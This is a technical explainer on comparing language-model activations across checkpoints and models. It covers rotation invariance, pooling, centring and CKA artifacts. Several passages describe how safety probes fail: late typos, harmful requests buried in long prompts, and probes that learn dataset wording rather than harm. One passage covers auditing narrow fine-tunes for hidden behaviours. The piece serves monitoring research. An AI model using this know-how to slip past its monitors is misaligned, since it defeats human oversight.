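# Comparing model internals across prompts, checkpoints and models: how normalization and alignment create or hide differences

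## What is being compared and which variation counts as nuisance

Researchers often compare language models by their activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from an input text to an output. They may want to know whether two models represent harmful requests alike, or whether a round of training changed how one model represents them. Two sets of activations can differ for reasons unrelated to the question, so researchers first remove some of the differences, for example by subtracting an average or by rotating one set onto the other. Much of the answer depends on this step, because removing too little can make two equivalent models look unrelated and removing too much can hide a real change.

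### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, or the average of that vector over several tokens. It contains d numbers, called coordinates, where d is the model's width. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096.

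A single coordinate seldom represents one concept, so language model researchers often look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, trace this approach back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". One tool that uses directions is the linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score w·x + b from an activation x, where w is a learned list of weights and b is an offset. A high score might mean that a request is harmful. Another is the steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior, for instance to make it refuse more often.

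Researchers also compare checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights. A developer might save one checkpoint after pretraining on general text (the base model) and another after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data.

To compare two models or two checkpoints, a researcher feeds both the same n inputs and stacks the activations into two matrices, X and Y. Each matrix has one column per coordinate and one row per input, with the inputs in the same order. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) uses this set-up and allows the matrices to have different widths. Because the rows are paired, the researcher can check whether inputs that lie close together in the first model also lie close together in the second, even if no coordinate of one model has an obvious counterpart in the other.

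### Why coordinates can be arbitrary

In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) describes two equally accurate image networks that encode "fluffy Persian cat" differently. One uses 512 numbers, beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other uses 2,048, beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. One cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the two networks hold different structure or the same structure written differently.

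The second case is provably possible for transformers. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the whole residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity. Multiplying by Q rotates or reflects vectors and preserves all lengths and angles.

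1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which produces the first activations, by Q. The stream now starts as XQ instead of X.
2. Put Qᵀ in front of every weight matrix W that takes input from the stream. The layer then computes XQQᵀW, which equals XW, exactly what it computed before.
3. Put Q behind every matrix that writes to the stream, so that each layer's contribution arrives already rotated.
4. Put Qᵀ in front of the output matrix, which undoes the rotation just before the model predicts a token.

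All layers add to one stream, so they must all use the same Q, as *ARO* (2026) explains. The remaining obstacle is the normalization step between layers. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each activation by its length, which a rotation does not change, as *QuaRot* (2024) points out. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, so the result depends on the choice of coordinates. The proof therefore first folds the gains into the next weight matrix. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average over coordinates, and Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into neighbouring matrices too.

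Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied the rotation to a trained model of 200 million parameters, whose normalization they had modified to have no preferred coordinates. The rotation changed the model's test loss of about 3.02 by less than the loss differs between two training runs with different random seeds.

Whether two models actually differ by a rotation has to be tested. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public model, trained from different random seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary, on one copy. On the other copies, from the third of six layers onward, it did worse than predicting the average activation. After one fitted rotation per pair of models, it recovered 85 to 99 per cent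 of the variance. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar result for separately trained models of different languages. After a rotation, the closest match to an English item was the correct French one 98 per cent of the time at the best layer.

Larger models from different pretraining runs can differ by more than a rotation. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, predicted the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, from those of its predecessor, Qwen2. R², the share of variance explained, is negative when a prediction is worse than using the average. It was −0.97 with raw coordinates, 0.15 after a fitted rotation and 0.47 with a general linear map. Rotation accounted for part of the mismatch between these two models, but a good deal remained that no rotation could remove.

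### What limits the freedom

The proof concerns what a transformer can compute, but training does make particular coordinates differ from the rest. In Elhage and colleagues' model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large features would spread thinly over all of them.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed the special coordinates on Adam, the optimizer that most developers use to train language models. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for every weight and scales each step accordingly. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that this matters because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. When training starts from a rotated copy of a model's internal factors, plain gradient descent follows the rotated path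 exactly, but Adam departs from it at the first step. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the special coordinates disappeared from a 12-million-parameter model when it was trained with stochastic gradient descent instead.

To measure how much the special coordinates matter for a comparison, De Varda and colleagues studied 12 models from six families. They matched each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another, then checked the match on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the models' own coordinates did better in every pair. The best rotation they could find did far better than either. Ignoring rotation therefore loses a little real information, but comparing only raw coordinates misses most of what the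 models share.

The argument also applies only to the residual stream. Inside a layer, the model applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, and a rotation would mix the units before that function acts. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions (a hard enough task, and networks with no spare units) two networks that agree up to a linear map in adjacent layers must also agree unit by unit, apart from rescaling. Sweeney shows that if RMSNorm's gains are kept as separate parameters, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the model are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. These limits matter when moving a list of numbered coordinates from one model to another.

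### Why a checkpoint and its fine-tune share coordinates

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so coordinate 17 of the fine-tuned model's residual stream begins as coordinate 17 of the base model's, and the same rows of the same matrices still act on it. Rotating the whole stream would require coordinated changes to every matrix and would not lower the loss, so training is unlikely to do it.

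Most of the evidence supports this. When Sweeney matched coordinates between models with a common base, 96 to 100 per cent of them matched the coordinate in the same position. Fitting a rotation anyway increased the error. A sparse autoencoder moved from a Qwen2.5 base model to its mathematics version had a normalized error of 0.67 with no map and 1.12 after the rotation. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) copies the internal states that a fine-tuned model computed for a prompt directly into the base model. For the habits and dispositions studied, this was enough to make the base model behave like the fine-tuned one.

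Shared coordinates are a starting condition, but training can move a model away from them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used cosine to compare activations for the same prompts before and after training. Cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It stayed at 0.9998 or higher for models trained with reinforcement learning alone, but fell to between 0.79 and 0.96 for models fine-tuned on long reasoning texts from a stronger model. The refusal direction can move much further, with cosines as low as 0.18 in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026). The coordinate frame itself drifts over most of a pretraining run. McCann's autoencoder, trained on Pythia at step 3,000, failed on the same run at step 143,000 and largely recovered after a rotation.

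A rotation between independently trained models is usually an accident of the random seed. When a fine-tuned model is rotated relative to its base model, training caused the rotation, which may be what the researcher wants to measure.

### The ladder of invariances

A measure is invariant to a transformation if the transformation doesn't change the measure's value. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) sorts similarity measures by the transformations they are invariant to.

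| Transformation ignored | Effect on an activation x | What the comparison can no longer detect |
|---|---|---|
| None | x stays as it is | Nothing is lost |
| Shift | x + c, with one c for all inputs | All prompts moving together, for example towards "harmful" |
| Uniform scaling | a·x, with one positive a | All activations growing or shrinking by one factor |
| Permutation | The same numbers in another order | Which coordinate carries what |
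| Rotation and reflection | Qx | Which direction carries what, and with which sign |
| Any invertible linear map | Ax | Distances and angles, and so how strongly the model marks a distinction |

The steps are only partly nested. A permutation is a special kind of rotation or reflection, and a rotation or reflection is a special kind of invertible linear map, but shifts are separate and can be combined with any of the others. Preprocessing is also part of choosing which variation to ignore, because it can add an invariance without changing the measure. For example, *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that subtracting each column's mean before the comparison makes any measure invariant to shifts.

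The top step fails when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, as with the 450 prompts that Tsatsos used in a model of width 4,096. If neither matrix has redundant rows, some invertible map carries X exactly onto Y, even if someone shuffles the rows of Y so that every prompt has the wrong partner. A measure that ignores all such maps therefore gives any two models a perfect score in this case. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues for stopping one step lower, at rotation and uniform scaling. Even then, as *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) observes, a fitted rotation is determined only along directions in which the inputs vary, and 450 prompts can cover at most 450 of the 4,096 dimensions.

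Ignoring a transformation means assuming that it is irrelevant to the question, and that assumption can be wrong. Nuisance variation is variation in the activations that is irrelevant to the question. A false difference is a reported difference that comes only from nuisance variation left in the data. A false sameness is a reported match that arises because the comparison removed the difference that mattered.

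### Four prompts in two dimensions

A toy model with two coordinates is enough to produce both errors. The first coordinate records whether a prompt is harmful, and the second records whether it is long. The table gives activations for four prompts in the original model and in two altered copies.

| Prompt | Original | Quarter turn | Harm axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
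| Harmful, short | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) |
| Harmless, long | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (2, 1) |
| Harmless, short | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |

The quarter turn preserves every distance between prompts, and harmful prompts separate from harmless ones just as cleanly as before, but along the second coordinate. Yet the cosine between the original and turned activations is exactly 0 for every prompt, as if they were unrelated. If the two columns come from independently trained models, this zero is a false difference. A score that ignores rotation, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) or orthogonal Procrustes, gives a perfect match.

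In the last column, the harm coordinate has changed sign. This preserves all distances between prompts, so the same two scores again indicate a perfect match. But suppose someone monitors the original model with a probe that uses the harm coordinate as its score and raises an alarm when it is positive. On the flipped copy, the probe raises an alarm for both harmless prompts and for neither harmful one. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, falls from 1 to 0. The perfect match is therefore a false sameness for anyone who relies on the probe. Excluding reflections would not help in a real model, because flipping the harm coordinate together with one that no prompt uses is an ordinary rotation.

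Whether a score misleads depends on its use. A test of whether two independently trained models share a concept has to ignore rotation, so both altered copies match the original. Both copies count as changed if the question is whether training changed a model, because that comparison should keep the coordinates the checkpoints share. A score can also be used to check whether a monitor still works after an update. The quarter turn breaks the probe too, since the first coordinate now tracks length and the probe's AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The raw cosine of 0 was misleading about shared concepts, but it correctly signaled a problem with the probe.

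Raw cosines also don't reliably show whether a monitor's scores will change. As Tsatsos points out, a probe responds only to movement along its weight vector w, so movement at right angles to w doesn't affect its score. Multiplying the length coordinate of all four original prompts by ten lowers the cosine between each prompt's original and rescaled vectors to 0.61, but it doesn't change the probe's scores.

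## Matching prompts, token positions and pooling

Each row of an activation matrix represents one input, so a text of many tokens has to become a single vector. Researchers usually take the vector at one token, most often the last, or average the vectors across all tokens (mean pooling). They also choose the text's wording, length and formatting before computing any similarity.

How much the choice of prompts, token positions and pooling matters depends on the comparison. If the same prompts go through two checkpoints of one model, both runs automatically have the same wording, token count and last token. If different prompts go through one model, such as English and French or harmful and harmless prompts, differences in form affect the activations along with differences in meaning. Two unrelated models can receive the same text, but their tokenizers will usually split it into different tokens.

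### Templates and tokenizers

Developers train chat models on prompts wrapped in a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) tested fine-tuned Llama models under several templates and found them generally safer with the chat markers than without. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) builds on the related observation that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the markers that follow the request. So a researcher who gives the chat model its template and the base model plain text may mistake the template's effect for an effect of training.

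Giving both checkpoints the chat template doesn't make them fully comparable, because a base model has usually had no training on it. One can run each checkpoint with and without the template. If adding the template to one checkpoint moves its activations as far as switching checkpoints does, the comparison is weak evidence of what training changed.

Tokenization can make it hard to compare texts token by token. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) lists this as a limitation, because the same sentence takes different numbers of tokens in different languages, which leaves no natural way to match them. The alternatives are to match whole texts, which requires pooling across tokens or choosing one token from each text, or to match only the tokens that both texts contain.

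### Which token to read

In most language models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. But the chat template adds tokens after the request, so the request and the template end at different positions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model refused at the end of the template. Comparing one model at the end of the request with another at the end of the template would therefore compare harmfulness with refusal, and would show a difference even if the models were identical.

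The activation at a single token also changes with trivial details of the prompt. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) mistyped one letter of a word and measured the angle between the activations with and without the typo. At the mistyped token, the angle averaged 43 to 56 degrees in three models. The effect fell below 15 per cent of that within about ten tokens, so a typo affects activations at the end of the prompt mainly when it comes late. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing a final question mark to a full stop rotated the end-of-turn activation by 7.9 degrees, and changing it to a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees, compared with an average of 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts.

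Small typing errors can weaken a monitor that reads a single token. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize malicious prompts from the end-of-turn token and set it to flag 1 per cent of benign ones. It caught 97.4 per cent of malicious prompts when they were cleanly typed, but 85.4 per cent when each had about three small typos, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so that number alone would not have revealed the problem. Averaging over the last 16 tokens cut the loss in detection from 12 percentage points to 0.9. With a typo in every second word, however, the average still lost 4.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the single token. Reading a single token from a short fixed suffix appended after the user's message reduced the loss from the late typos to 0.6 points.

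### How averaging makes long texts look alike

Averaging has a problem of its own, which Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive from a simple model. They write the activation of token i as

h_i = μ + σε_i

where μ is a vector common to all tokens at that layer, ε_i is random noise with variance 1 in each of the d coordinates, and σ sets the size of the noise. Transformer activations do tend to share a direction, a property called anisotropy. The cosine of two averages, over m and n tokens, then follows in three steps.

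1. Averaging leaves μ as it is and shrinks the noise. The squared length of the noise falls from σ²d to σ²d/n.
2. Independent noise vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other and to μ. The dot product of the two averages is therefore about ‖μ‖².
3. The squared lengths of the averages are about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m and ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

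expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), with ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖².

Mitra and Kumar check this on random vectors with ‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1 and d = 4,096, so ρ is 40.96. For two texts of 100 tokens, the formula gives a cosine of 1/1.4096, or 0.71. If the second text has 30 tokens, the cosine drops to 0.55.

| Tokens in first text | Tokens in second text | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.20 |
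| 100 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 333 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.96 |

None of these "texts" says anything. The rise from 0.20 to 0.96 comes entirely from averaging.

The effect is less extreme in real texts, because the tokens of a text about cooking, for example, share something beyond μ, and averaging preserves that too. The averages of two long texts on different subjects will converge to different values. The formula describes how much similarity length can add, but it doesn't imply that long texts become indistinguishable.

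For two texts of equal length n, the cosine is most sensitive to length when ρ is about equal to n, and less sensitive when ρ is much larger or smaller. Mitra and Kumar state their model for the case where ‖μ‖ is much larger than σ√d, but in their random vectors ‖μ‖ is 10 and σ√d is 64. If the condition did hold, with ‖μ‖ ten times σ√d for example, even two single tokens would have a cosine of 0.99, so length could barely change it.

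### Length and "Python proximity"

In their main experiment, Mitra and Kumar examined a claim that code models process other programming languages by way of Python. They ran solutions to 164 programming problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go through four code models. For each language other than Python, they computed "Python proximity", its similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the remaining languages. The length ratio, the shortest token count divided by the longest, explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variance in Python proximity by itself. The depth of the code's syntax tree and the share of tokens in common added almost nothing.

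The effect was weaker for ordinary language. In Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, the length ratio explained 23 per cent of the variance in cosine over 442 English-French sentence pairs and 33 per cent over 428 English-German pairs. It explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in CKA for both language pairs.

Length clearly affects these cosines, but it can't explain why Python would look closer to the other languages on average. Mitra and Kumar write that Python's similarity to them is inflated because Python solutions have the fewest tokens. By their own formula, however, a shorter text has a *lower* cosine with everything. The regression is consistent with the formula, since proximity rises as the length ratio approaches 1, that is, as the Python solution gets closer in length to the rest. Length can therefore explain why Python looks closer on some problems than on others, but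 correcting for it should bring Python closer still.

The ratio is also a poor summary of length. Texts of 100 and 300 tokens have the same ratio as texts of 10 and 30, but with the synthetic values the formula gives an expected cosine of 0.79 for the first pair and 0.29 for the second. In the synthetic test as described, the second text is the longer one, with 100 tokens divided by the ratio. It gets shorter as the ratio rises from 0.3 to 1, and the expected cosine falls from 0.79 to 0.71. In the code experiment, the relationship has the opposite sign. Studies that control for length should report or match both token counts.

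Mitra and Kumar make a similar slip in explaining a result on CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one space. With mean pooling, caption length explained under 1 per cent of the variance. They attribute this to CLIP being less anisotropic and so having a small ρ, but ‖μ‖ is in the denominator of ρ, so less anisotropy means a *larger* ρ. A very large ρ can also produce a small effect, so the result needn't contradict the formula, but it doesn't confirm the formula for the reason they give. The test also compared every caption with one fixed image of random noise, while the formula assumes that both sides come from the same distribution.

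This puts less earlier work in doubt than the paper suggests. It cites two studies of whether multilingual models "think in English" as relying on mean-pooled cosine. But Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, mainly used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer to see which word it would predict there. They applied it only at the last token of each prompt. Schut and colleagues also used the logit lens, along with steering vectors and a method for locating stored facts. The length effect in averaged cosines does not affect those findings.

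### Whether CKA removes the length effect

On CodeLlama-7B, replacing cosine with CKA changed the standardized coefficient of the length ratio from +0.86 to −0.37. The variance explained by all three predictors together fell from 72 to 13 per cent. Mitra and Kumar treat the CKA figure as the corrected one and conclude that Python isn't privileged.

Mitra and Kumar give two reasons for trusting CKA. The first, that it involves no averaging over tokens, is true. The second is that it is invariant to invertible linear maps, which they say covers a shift along μ. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the 2019 paper that proposed CKA for comparing networks, shows that the only linear maps it ignores are rotation and uniform scaling. A shift also isn't a linear map. Centring, which subtracts the column means, would make CKA ignore shifts, but Mitra and Kumar's printed formula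 leaves it out.

Another result from the same paper suggests that data preparation mattered. The RV coefficient, an older measure, gave a length coefficient of +0.51. Linear CKA and the RV coefficient are the same quantity under different names, so they can't give opposite signs on the same matrices. The two calculations must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the centring. Until someone identifies the difference, the flip to −0.37 is weak evidence about Python.

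### Very large activations at the first token

The CKA values are also strangely high. For Mistral-7B, the average was 0.9997 for both English-French and English-German. Mitra and Kumar interpret this as near-complete convergence between the languages, but a few very large activation values could produce the same score.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of entries in a model's activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was around 2,600, against a median of 0.2, and these entries always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token, while Mistral-7B also had them at other punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B they appeared in layer 2 and persisted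 until layer 30 of 32, so choosing a different layer rarely avoids them.

These entries carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average values, LLaMA2-7B performed as before, with a mean accuracy of 68.9 per cent on five tasks. Setting the entries to zero reduced accuracy to 36.8 per cent, so the model depends on them but uses them as constants. This is partly unavoidable at the first token. As *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a token that can't attend to later tokens has the same activation whatever text follows it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump in activation size to a single layer, after which the direction stays stable, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the jump happens once one particular coordinate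 passes a threshold.

One such token can dominate an average. Suppose two 100-token texts have the same first-token vector, of length 1,000, and their other vectors all have length 1. Those other 99 vectors all point in one direction in the first text and in another direction in the second, and the two directions are perpendicular to each other and to the first token's vector. The cosine of the averages is 1,000² / (1,000² + 99²), or about 0.99, even though the two texts' vectors have nothing in common after the first token.

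In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found while debugging that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs. A single early token caused this, and the study excluded position 0 from then on. Mitra and Kumar average over every position, and a model of equal-sized noise around a shared mean doesn't describe a token like this.

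The same tokens can dominate CKA. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a bound for the matrix X whose rows are a text's tokens. Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest singular value σ₁, which measures how much of the matrix lies along its single strongest direction, satisfies

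σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the other tokens line up with the first. The total over all directions is M + R. If M is far larger than R, nearly everything lies along one direction and the matrix is almost of rank one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed this in the middle layers of models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. When they stopped LLaMA3-8B from building up the large first token, the collapse onto one direction disappeared as well.

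To get matching rows from two languages, Mitra and Kumar calculated the 0.9997 using only tokens that occur in both sentences, with a minimum of three, and averaged over the middle layers. An English sentence and its French translation share names and numbers, but also commas, full stops and possibly a marker for the start of the text. In Mistral-7B, some of those tokens have very large activations. If the same giant row appears in both matrices, CKA will be close to 1 regardless of the other rows. Without centring, a large shared mean would have the same effect. The small number of rows would also bring CKA close to 1, because a few random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other in any model, so the similarities between them are much the same.

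The code models give some reason to suspect an artifact. The average CKA between Python and the other languages was 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B, and it would be odd for programming languages to converge so much more in one size of a model than in another. Both models derive from Llama 2, where the 13B version has giant activations only at the first token, while the 7B version also has them at a full stop or line break whose position varies with the text. This difference might explain the gap, though that is a guess. One could test for an artifact by recomputing the score without these tokens, and by pairing each English sentence with the wrong French one. If the score stays at 0.9997 with the wrong translations, it doesn't measure shared meaning.

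Dropping the first token is the minimum precaution when averaging activations across tokens. It isn't enough for models like Mistral-7B, so it is safer to check the norm of every token's activation and exclude tokens with extreme norms wherever they occur. Coordinates that are large at every token need rescaling instead.

### Long prompts and safety monitors

Pooling also determines whether a safety monitor can detect a short harmful passage in a long prompt. A linear probe applied to averaged activations gives the average of its scores on the individual tokens. If 50 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they have only 0.006 per cent of the weight in that average.

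Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how pooling affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on both short prompts and long ones that placed similar requests among whole code repositories. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.7 per cent of the short attacks and 99.1 per cent of the long ones. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average can cause false positives on long prompts, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless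 prompts, without training on long text.

In comparisons between models, a probe's accuracy on short test prompts does little to predict its accuracy on long ones. Two monitors that agree on the short prompts may differ completely on the long ones only because they pool differently.

### Harmful and harmless prompts that differ in form

Many safety comparisons start from a mean difference, the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Researchers often take the two sets from different public datasets, so the mean difference also includes every other difference between the datasets.

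In the toy model with one coordinate for harm and one for length, the mean difference over all four prompts is (4, 0), which is purely harm. If the harmful set contains only the long prompt and the harmless set only the short one, the mean difference is (2, 1) − (−2, −1) = (4, 2). If training then multiplies the length coordinate by ten and leaves harm unchanged, the difference becomes (4, 20). The cosine between the two differences is 0.61, and a researcher would report that the harm direction had moved a long way. With matched prompts, the difference would be (4, 0) before and after training. Unmatched sets can also hide a real change. If training erased the harm coordinate completely, the two sets would still separate perfectly by length.

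Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that real probes rely on this kind of difference. They trained probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, and accuracy on held-out prompts exceeded 98 per cent. They then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests to avoid the harmful prompts' pattern, accuracy recovered to 83 to 100 per cent. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

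Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn surface patterns. Their experiment is weaker evidence about whether the model represents harm, because their training sets differed in phrasing as well as in harmfulness. A probe could therefore score well from phrasing alone, even if the model represented harm clearly.

A surface pattern in the prompts can hide changes between checkpoints because it can be available from the start of training. In an exploratory forum post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B through training with harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. The AUROC for separating the two sets was already around 0.9 near random initialization, before the model could have learned anything about harm. After they reworded the test prompts, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at the early checkpoints and then rose during training,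 a change that the unmatched prompts had hidden almost entirely.

One remedy is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless rewrite that keeps its template, sentence pattern, final punctuation and token count, though the pairs will still differ in their alarming words. Wang and colleagues found that probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, as harmful, and Tsatsos reports 29 to 42 per cent for similar prompts. The harmless set should therefore include some prompts with violent words, and the harmful set some that sound innocent.

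## Centring, scaling and whitening activations

Even when prompts and token positions match, activations have properties that are unrelated to the research question but affect the comparison. A model's activations may all point in roughly the same direction, and one model's activation values may be hundreds of times larger than another's. Researchers therefore transform activations before computing a similarity, usually by subtracting an average, rescaling, or both. In the formulas below, x is an activation and μ is the average activation over a set of prompts.

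### Subtracting a mean

Centring replaces each activation x with x − μ, where μ is the mean activation. This removes what the prompts share, which matters most for cosines, because a large shared vector brings the cosine between any two activations close to 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that centring also makes cosine invariant to shifts.

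When comparing two checkpoints, one can subtract each checkpoint's own mean or subtract the base model's mean from both. Suppose fine-tuning adds (3, 0) to each of the toy model's four activations, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Subtracting each checkpoint's own mean gives two identical sets, which hides the shift. The shift remains if we subtract the base model's mean, which is (0, 0), from both. The two harmless prompts are then at (1, 1) and (1, −1) after fine-tuning, and a probe that flags positive values of the first coordinate would flag both. The mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts also hides the shift, because fine-tuning adds the same constant to both means and it cancels.

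For independently trained models, each model's own mean is the only sensible choice. Their coordinates don't correspond and their widths may differ, so one model's mean has no meaning in the other. A fine-tuned model usually shares its base model's coordinates, and there a shift is a real change that one can measure separately. Let δ_i be the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation for prompt i, and δ̄ the average of these differences. Then

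average of ‖δ_i‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + average of ‖δ_i − δ̄‖²

Here ‖δ̄‖² measures the size of the constant shift, and the remaining term measures how much the change varies from prompt to prompt. Centring each checkpoint on its own mean discards ‖δ̄‖².

### A constant shift that revealed the training data

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this shift can be very informative. They studied 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each version built to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, and six played a guessing game in which they hid a word. The last preferred cats after training on number sequences.

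Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and computed δ̄ at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these vectors with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records the words the model then predicts. At the best position for each model, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. When they used the vectors to steer the models, the models wrote text that resembled their training data.

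An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to the two models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. Another language model scored the agents, which Minder and colleagues acknowledge adds noise, but the gap is large.

To test what the shift did, they replaced each fine-tuned activation's component along δ̄ with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text got better in two. This fits their explanation that the models had overfitted. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its loss by encoding that subject all the time.

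Centring each checkpoint's activations on their own mean over the same texts and positions makes the mean difference δ̄ exactly zero, so δ̄ no longer carries any information about how the checkpoints differ.

Minder and colleagues stress that such fine-tunes are artificial. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the level for recognizing the broad topic. The ordinary documents also made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. Own-mean centring may therefore discard little useful evidence when the question concerns ordinary chat training, but an auditor looking for narrow, undisclosed training would lose strong evidence.

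### Dividing by length

Replacing x with x/‖x‖ gives every activation a length of 1. Cosine similarity does this implicitly. This can remove very large differences in length between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read activations from three models at just under half their depth. The activations had a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Among texts of the same class, such as positive reviews, the variance per coordinate averaged about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model. Distances between texts are therefore about 600 to 800 times larger in Gemma, but this does not show how well either model separates them.

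If every layer reads the residual stream through RMSNorm, the model's overall scale is as arbitrary as its rotation. Multiplying the embeddings and everything the layers write by 100 makes all residual stream activations 100 times longer. RMSNorm divides this factor out, so the outputs stay the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Scale also matters wherever a method contains a fixed number. A regularization constant of 1 would be far larger than the Llama variances and negligible next to the Gemma ones, so Sadeghi and Becker express their constant as a multiple of each model's average variance. Yao and colleagues describe the same problem in steering, where some methods normalize the steering vector and others don't, so the same coefficient can shift activations by different amounts.

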